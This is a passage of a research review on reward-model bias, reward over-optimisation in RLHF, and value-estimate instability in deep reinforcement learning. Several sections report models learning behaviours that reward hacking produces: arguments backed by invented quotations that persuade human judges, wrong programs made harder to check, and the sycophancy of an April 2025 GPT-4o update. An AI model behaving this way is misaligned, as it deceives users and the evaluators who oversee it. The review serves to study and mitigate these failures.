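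Reward models seem biased against doubt more than in favour of emphasis. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, earlier research found that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with added expressions of certainty, and gave negative scores to those that expressed doubt. A policy that exploited this would state its answers plainly, without hedges, much as in the dissertation and birthday examples.

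Fein and colleagues also removed most of the bias. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents hedging. Removing the activations' component along that direction cut Skywork-Llama-8B's hedging penalty from 27.1 points to 0.8, and the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that much of the penalty comes from a fairly simple response to the wording, which contributes little to the reward model's other judgements.

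### Does a biased reward make a policy surer?

Fein and colleagues did not train any policies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and four random seeds. Skywork-Llama-8B was among the reward models that penalised hedging most, but the policy's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

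Stated confidence did rise when the researchers tried to correct a different bias, toward long answers, by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%, although multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The AUC for stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

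Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the missing hedges as confidence. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers may simply have left the model less room to work out the facts. The experiment shows that changing a reward can cause overconfidence, but not that this reward model's bias against hedging causes it on its own.

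The result without a length penalty suggests that a reward model with this bias doesn't always make a policy surer. The evidence is not decisive, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been through preference training at Meta and may have picked up the bias then. The training prompts also came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of user requests, most of which don't ask for a confidence score. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, confidence rose close to its maximum when the training prompts asked for a score and the reward model's input included it. A policy seems most likely to learn a reward model's bias about confidence when the responses scored in training regularly include statements of confidence.

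### Wrong answers that persuade human judges

A wrong answer can also be convincing because of its supporting argument, even if the model never states how sure it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes such arguments harder for people to recognise as wrong. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", for "unintended sophistry".

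Wen and colleagues' first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Llama 2 7B had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it with PPO on two rewards. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena data, which comes from a website where users compare the responses of two models.

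The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Human judges then assessed the model's answers to 250 questions per task, both before and after training, without knowing which model wrote each one. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions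 the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False positive rate before | After | Judges' overall error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report rises of 24.1% for QuALITY with the task-specific reward and 18.3% for APPS, both of which are percentage points. The overall share of answers that judges approved also rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

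After training, arguments for wrong answers in QuALITY were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure let the judge find the mistake.

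Less careful judging doesn't seem to explain the result. Judges used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most judges made more errors when assessing the trained models' output, including 90% of those who assessed programs. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness, the false positive rate rose much less.

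### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that the QuALITY set-up made it almost impossible for the model to learn to answer correctly.

During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient. The reward model's score was based only on the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the story.

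A policy in that position can't find the right answer to most questions, and its reward doesn't depend on finding it. It can still make its arguments sound more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supplied starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. The reward hacking they were looking for had disappeared. In the original set-up, the proxy reward had risen while accuracy slipped slightly.

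For the rerun, Chandna and colleagues also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, because the full stories were too long for Llama 2. They asked the model to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. To separate the effect of these changes from that of the full stories, they also tested the new model and prompts on the shortened stories. In that test, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose.

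So the full stories explain most of the gain in accuracy, but they can't be the only reason the reward hacking disappeared. The new base model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which. This makes the original result look fragile, but it also means the missing text may not fully explain that result.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either, so their rerun can't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. A model can become more accurate and also give more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. Suppose the false positive rate in the rerun had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Judges would have accepted a wrong answer on about 24% of all questions before training (51% wrong, of which 46.7% accepted) and about 20% afterwards (28% wrong,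 of which 70.2% accepted). They would have accepted fewer wrong answers overall, but each wrong answer would have been harder to catch.

These criticisms apply less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

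Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They meant the reward model, which wasn't given the story, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They still described the effect as unintended but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

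Wen and colleagues modelled their set-up on earlier research, but Chandna and colleagues object that this research gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs for the task-specific reward, and the story is not among them, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right to say that the paper never mentions the missing information. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission, and a reader could easily miss it.

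The QuALITY experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when the reward can't detect errors. It gives little idea of how often ordinary preference training produces misleading arguments, because there the model can read the text it is asked about. The original finding would apply best to tasks where raters can't check the answer, such as judging a long technical report in a few minutes.

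### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a change to the reward seems to have affected a widely used model. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour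 was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The case supports the view that optimising for people's approval can make a deployed model worse in ways that approval ratings don't reveal. It is weak evidence about factual errors, because OpenAI's account concerned flattery, agreement and the encouragement of harmful emotions or impulses, and gave no figures for factual accuracy or stated confidence. The update also made several changes at once, so the case can't show how much the new reward contributed.

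A model that agrees with a mistaken user makes a factual error, and reward models can encourage this. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which their five reward models gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models then preferred agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. But a sycophantic model takes its errors from the user, so it may give up a correct answer as readily as it defends a false one. OpenAI's account does not show whether the April update made GPT-4o's own mistakes more frequent or more assured in tone.

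## Can over-optimisation be limited while the reward stays imperfect?

Every learned reward has errors, so developers can either limit how far training exploits these errors or correct them as they appear. If the reward is the main cause of over-optimisation, both approaches should delay or prevent the fall in true quality. It is less clear whether they also reduce confident errors, because most tests of these approaches measure only gold reward or win rate.

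### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, although Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such a penalty can protect the true reward at all. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if

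e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0,

which means that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. The starting policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so once in a thousand responses raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.013 nats. A policy that produces an error above a million once in a million responses gains the same 1.5 with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the tail is light, such as a chance of e^(−t), a policy that produces an error above t once in t responses gains about 1, and its divergence stays near 1 nat however high t is.

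The theorem applies when the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the starting policy. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while their true reward approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's. No penalty on KL divergence alone can rule out these policies. But the theorem shows only that they exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

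The penalty does work if V and X are both light-tailed and independent. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp((V + X)/β), which splits into one factor for V and one for X. Weakening the penalty therefore still moves the policy towards higher V. If V has no upper limit, the expected true reward can grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

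Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a decline, so the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. For example, errors might average zero at every level of quality but be large only for mediocre responses. Nearly all of the highest scores would then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

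Developers can prevent heavy tails by capping the reward, but that doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In the earlier example with three answers, no proxy score was above 2, and strong optimisation still converged on the confident falsehood.

### Doing without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same preference data. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

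For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about equally well.

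Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which constrains the model's probabilities too little. DPO compares only the two responses in each pair. If both fall from a probability of 0.4 to 0.04, the difference between their log-ratios stays the same, and so does the loss, but 92% of the probability now belongs to responses that appear in no comparison. In a small artificial problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to unseen responses.

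DPO over-optimises even though it has no critic, which is evidence against the view that over-optimisation requires faulty value learning. Best-of-n sampling had already provided similar evidence, but DPO also updates the model's weights. A bad critic could still worsen over-optimisation in PPO. DPO raises or lowers the probability of a whole response at once, so the result doesn't rule out problems caused by giving every token the same credit.

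The experiment also does not show that DPO makes models more confident. The only measure of quality was GPT-4's win rate on summaries, and a summary can lose for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as being too long or leaving out the main point.

### Combining several reward models

Larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling them up isn't always feasible. An ensemble instead combines several reward models. The simplest version averages their scores, so that errors peculiar to one model partly cancel. If the errors have a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance u², the average of k models has an error variance of

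s² + u²/k.

If each reward model's error has a part shared by all the models and an independent part, both with a variance of 1, then a single model's error variance is 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, but averaging more can't bring it below 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished responses. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors had less in common. But some forms of reward hacking persisted even then, because every member made similar errors.

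Another approach subtracts a penalty from the average score when the reward models disagree. Suppose three reward models score a confident falsehood 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unusual but correct answer 1.0, 2.2 and 3.4. The correct answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, but its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, against 0.1 for the falsehood. Subtracting half the standard deviation from each average leaves the correct answer with 1.6 and the falsehood with 1.95. So the penalty can favour a falsehood that every reward model overrates.

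*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that errors shared by all the reward models in an ensemble do damage when they vary from response to response, and that disagreement between the models can't reveal them. A shared error that raises the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount is harmless, because the ranking stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a policy is trained on an ensemble with a shared bias, it converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased average as the ensemble grows. If labellers tend to favour assured answers, adding reward models trained on their choices won't remove that bias.

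### Preparing for a wrong reward

Robust optimisation assumes that the scores may be wrong by up to some total amount δ and looks for a policy that would still do well. The usual form maximises the worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for the same possible reward.

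Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 2. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each response a probability of one third, regardless of the scores. Minimising the worst-case regret gives them probabilities of about 53%, 43% and 3%, which follow the ranking and are split mainly between the two responses with close scores.

For language models, the method adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus favours responses with a high score and a low probability, and δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with this method and several others. They then compared the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as the gain over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

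| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, so the benefit that Eisenstein and colleagues found doesn't carry over to every set-up. However, the policy was very small, and Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose their own method's settings. A peak also shows only how much a method gained before quality fell, and all the methods could deteriorate if the policy moved far enough.

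The regret method also depends heavily on the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as the worst-case method if the ranking is correct. But if a confident falsehood ranks first, the regret method will usually give it the largest share of probability. Their comparison used gold reward and did not test factual accuracy or calibration.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new human judgements during training can correct errors that ensembles miss. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model first learns from the starting policy's responses, few of which deserve high scores, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves. In iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the updated policy, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the policy continues training with the new scores.

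This might work because over-optimisation makes the error common enough to correct, as the three-answer example shows. The starting policy gives the confident falsehood once in a thousand responses, so 1,000 comparisons (2,000 responses) would include it about twice. Once optimisation has raised its share to 11.7%, the same number of comparisons would include it about 234 times.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested the process in simulations, with a gold model providing the labels. Over-optimisation decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option because it doesn't carry over what the policy learned from an earlier, worse reward model, but it also limits how far the policy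 can improve.

These simulations assume that labellers recognise errors when they see them. The gold model applies the same standard in every round, whereas people may approve a false but convincing answer each time. Wen and colleagues' judges accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers in one test, so more labels from such judges could reinforce the errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies and evaluators often adapt to each other by settling on shared blind spots. Each round of new labels also takes time and money.

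### Reward models that follow the policy

A cheaper option is to update the reward model without new human labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes while processing a response. After each policy update, they retrain only the small part of the reward model that reads these states and produces the score.

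The method trains on the reward model's own scores, treating the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Late in training, responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, so a second term in the loss widens the gaps between them.

With Llama-3-8B and RLOO, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 28.4% to 34.5%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

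The reward model could be trained on its own mistakes. If it scores a confident falsehood highest and a hesitant correct answer lowest, the update uses that ranking as a label and widens the gap between their scores. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise in the scores should average out, but a consistent bias towards confident answers would not. Their tests of the policy use win rates and scores from a language model judge, which don't measure factual errors separately.

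### Accuracy is not enough

Researchers often judge a repaired reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, as Huang and colleagues do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even 100% accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient methods such as PPO and RLOO also depend on the gaps between them. If all likely responses get almost the same score, their advantages are close to zero and training barely changes the policy.

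Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the scores for the starting policy's responses, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

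They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the gaps between gold scores while keeping the scores in the same order. The table covers the proxies trained on the two most extreme mixtures, the gold reward, and the compressed gold reward, all on a common scale.

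| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

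A high-variance reward may be useful in a short training run but harmful in a longer one. Training with proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark of other models' responses could therefore lead developers to pick the wrong reward model. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy.

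High accuracy doesn't make a reward safe either, as the three-answer example showed. Razin and colleagues measured quality by gold reward alone, so their experiments can't show which reward models produce more confident errors.

### Testing a remedy on factual questions

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested their trained policies on factual questions. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative features and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. Training pushes most weights close to zero, which should remove features that only happen to accompany good answers.

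Length is one such feature. On a set of comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the new one.

Duan and colleagues then used a reward model of this kind to train two policies with PPO. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, while the other methods they tested scored between 30.6% and 52.1%. A second model, based on Llama 3 8B, improved from 48.5% to 54.3%, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

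The training used only 20,000 general prompts, so the first gain is too large to have come mostly from new knowledge. More likely, PPO changed how the model presented its answers or made it better at using facts it already knew. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each response. On average they favoured the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, but one of them favoured the original in 42%.

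Some of the gain on TriviaQA could also come from the models guessing where they used to abstain. The scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals or measure how confident the wrong answers were. The corrected rewards PPO-M and PPO-C reduced calibration error, but Leng and colleagues designed them to correct stated confidence, not to prevent over-optimisation in general.

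## How unstable is value learning in deep reinforcement learning?

Correcting the reward would not help if the algorithm learned the wrong values from it. The theory of approximate dynamic programming shows that this can happen, but not how often. Most experiments on the question use video games and simulated robots. One advantage over language is that the game or simulator computes the reward exactly, so researchers can rule out a faulty reward model when value estimates go wrong.

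### Deep Q-learning on 57 games

The usual test case is the deep Q-network (DQN), a program from DeepMind that learned to play many Atari games by Q-learning, using a neural network to estimate the value of each possible move. DQN stores its experience and trains on samples of it, so much of the data comes from older versions of the policy. It works even though it therefore has all three parts of the deadly triad (function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning).

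Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the learned values go wrong. They combined four ways of computing the target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the stored data, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, about 57,000 runs in all, with roughly 20 million frames per run.

They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set the discount γ at 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They called any estimate beyond this bound "soft divergence". True values are usually far below 100, so an agent could overestimate them badly without crossing the threshold.

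The values did not grow without limit in any run. They often exceeded a million, but then usually fell back below 100. The two-state example does the same once it has an extra parameter. Permanent divergence, the worst outcome the theory allows, therefore seems rare with deep networks.

### Two common repairs

One way to reduce this instability is to use a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the training targets. In these experiments, the program refreshed the copy every 10,000 frames. Between refreshes, raising a state's estimated value can't raise its own target.

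The other is double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by choosing the next move with one network and estimating that move's value with another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the method to DQN by using the target network as the second network. It showed that estimation errors can cause overestimation even in deterministic problems, and that reducing overestimation improved play on Atari games.

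The two ideas give four possible targets. Suppose the current network values two possible next moves at 5 and 7, and the older copy values them at 6 and 4.

| Method | Network that chooses the move | Network that values it | Value used in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 7 |
| Target Q-learning | Copy | Copy | 6 |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Copy | Current | 5 |
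| Double Q-learning | Current | Copy | 4 |

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of plain Q-learning runs and 33% of runs with inverse double Q-learning, which corrects for overestimation but still takes its values from the network in training. The two methods that took their values from a separate copy of the network were the most stable. One of them, double Q-learning, had soft divergence in about 10% of runs. So overestimation and moving targets both contribute to the instability.

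Double Q-learning in this form doesn't completely remove overestimation. The copy is only an older version of the same network, so both tend to overrate the same moves. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions that shared only some layers. This version overestimated less and did better than the usual one on 47 of the 57 games.

### Returns, data and network size

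Van Hasselt and colleagues also varied how many actual rewards go into a target before an estimate takes over. An n-step return is

r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1)·r_(t+n−1) + γ^n·V(s_(t+n)).

With one-step returns, 94% of plain Q-learning runs had soft divergence. With ten-step returns, 21% did. The other three methods showed the same trend.

Longer returns limit how much error accumulates because errors pass through fewer estimates. If each n-step target adds an error of at most ε, the total error with discount factor γ is at most ε + γ^n·ε + γ^(2n)·ε + … = ε/(1 − γ^n). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε for one-step returns and about 10.5ε for ten-step returns. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the same scaling for a method that evaluates several actions at a time.

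Soft divergence also depended on the choice of training data. Some versions of DQN replay surprising experiences more often, which takes the data further from what the current policy would encounter. As surprising experiences were favoured more strongly, the rate of soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The two repairs therefore reduce the danger of off-policy data but don't remove it.

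Plain Q-learning had soft divergence in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a larger network can keep the values of different states more separate. Network size made little difference to double Q-learning. However, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used exact answers to separate the sources of error and found that large networks made learning more stable. The effect of size is therefore unsettled, and even the largest network in the Atari experiments was tiny by current standards.

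### Impossible values and good scores

Settings with soft divergence usually led to lower game scores. But some plain Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with values of around 1,000. An agent picks the move with the highest value, so overrating every move by the same amount doesn't change its choice. The largest networks produced the best scores, but also the most impossible values under plain Q-learning. The best setting combined plain Q-learning, the least stable of the four methods, with a large network and ten-step returns.

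The correlation doesn't prove that impossible values cause poor play. Ten-step returns, for instance, also carry reward information back to earlier moves more quickly, which could improve scores by itself.

### Critics that fit their targets but not the truth

Unlike Q-learning, PPO uses value estimates only to help train a separate policy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated robots learning to walk and hop.

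They found that, on states the critic had not trained on, its predictions were close to its training targets but about 50% off the true values. The critic had learned to predict its targets, but the targets were poor estimates of the true values.

Bootstrapping helps explain the gap, since distant rewards have less weight in the critic's targets than in the true value when λ is below 1. At the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used (γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95), a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of 37% in the true value but only 0.2% in the target. However, the critic was also close to the actual returns on the states in its training data, which suggests that poor generalisation to new states contributed to the gap too.

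The researchers then looked at the gradient, the direction in which an update should change the policy. On the humanoid robot, they approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number for one update. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Agreement was poor, particularly on harder tasks and later in training, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative.

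PPO also maximises a simpler objective at each update, which should track the true reward as long as the policy changes only a little. The two moved together early in training, but later, updates that raised the objective often lowered the true reward. Using far more samples largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

Despite these problems, the agents kept improving. Weak gradient estimates can be enough for learning because their errors partly cancel over many updates. If each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates has a similarity of about 0.7. This is only a rough guide, since the policy changes after every update. The critic also helped despite being inaccurate, as agents trained without one earned only about a tenth as much reward.

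Ilyas and colleagues did not train any agents with an accurate critic, so their results don't show how much the critic's errors reduce performance. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) came closer to measuring this. Its method regularly makes randomly altered copies of the critic and keeps the version that best predicts the returns. With 25 runs per method on five simulated robots, it raised PPO's average final return on every task, by 8% to 36%. On the one-legged hopping robot, the average similarity between repeated gradient estimates was also about 0.1 higher.

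Marchesini and Amato think the gap between theory and practice may be smaller than the earlier results suggested. They also explain the critic's errors differently, saying that critics in algorithms like PPO usually learn from actual returns, without bootstrapping, but get stuck in poor local optima. If they are right, a critic that doesn't learn from its own predictions can still be inaccurate enough to reduce an agent's reward.

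### Errors that build up over a long task

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, designed a task like a combination lock to show what bootstrapping does over many steps. One version has 512 states in a fixed order, with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until the lock opens, and rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

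The researchers trained two versions of DQN on data that covered the states evenly, one with one-step returns and the other with 64-step returns. Both already had target networks and double Q-learning. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, success fell faster with one-step returns. The two versions had similar temporal-difference errors, so their predictions fitted their own targets about equally well. But the one-step version's predictions were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

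Small errors in the same direction can produce this pattern. Crossing 512 states takes 511 moves, so if each one-step target is 0.1 too high, the estimate at the start is about 51 too high. With 64-step returns, the chain has only eight targets, and the same error in each adds up to 0.8. The early states also have the smallest margin for error. A wrong action at the first state wastes only one step, so its true value is just one point below that of the right action, whereas a wrong action at the 400th state wastes 400 steps. The training loss alone would not reveal the problem.

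Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates to the target network helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues accept that an untested combination, such as a much larger network with a very low learning rate, might still work. The experiment therefore shows that one-step learning performs badly on long tasks but does not prove that it must fail at them.

They also tested four difficult robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps for each. On a puzzle with 20 buttons, switching from one-step to 25-step returns raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. On a task of moving eight cubes, the rate was 0% with both. A method that generated subgoals and imitated the recorded behaviour, without learning any values, reached 27% on the cubes. So errors in value estimates were not the only obstacle in long tasks.

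### When longer returns backfire

Longer returns have a cost when the data are off-policy, because they include whatever the recorded agent did next. If ten blunders follow a good move in the data, a ten-step return makes the good move look bad. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, therefore keep the one-step target and use longer stretches of data only as a check on it. The check relies on an inequality for the best possible policy:

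Q*(s_i, a_i) ≥ E[r_i + γr_(i+1) + … + γ^(j−i−1)·r_(j−1) + γ^(j−i) · max over a of Q*(s_j, a)].

Taking one recorded action and then playing as well as possible must be at least as good as following more of the recorded actions before doing so. If an estimate falls below this lower limit, a penalty pushes it up. A second penalty pushes a later estimate down if it would make the recorded route look better than the best move at an earlier state. Blunders in the data only reduce the lower limit, so they don't reduce the value of a good move.

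The researchers tested their new method on a giant maze that a simulated humanoid takes thousands of steps to cross. One-step learning never succeeded. Four-step returns, the best of the lengths tested, had a success rate of 38.4%, compared with 6.1% for 64-step returns. The new method, using stretches of 64 steps, had a success rate of 75.7%.

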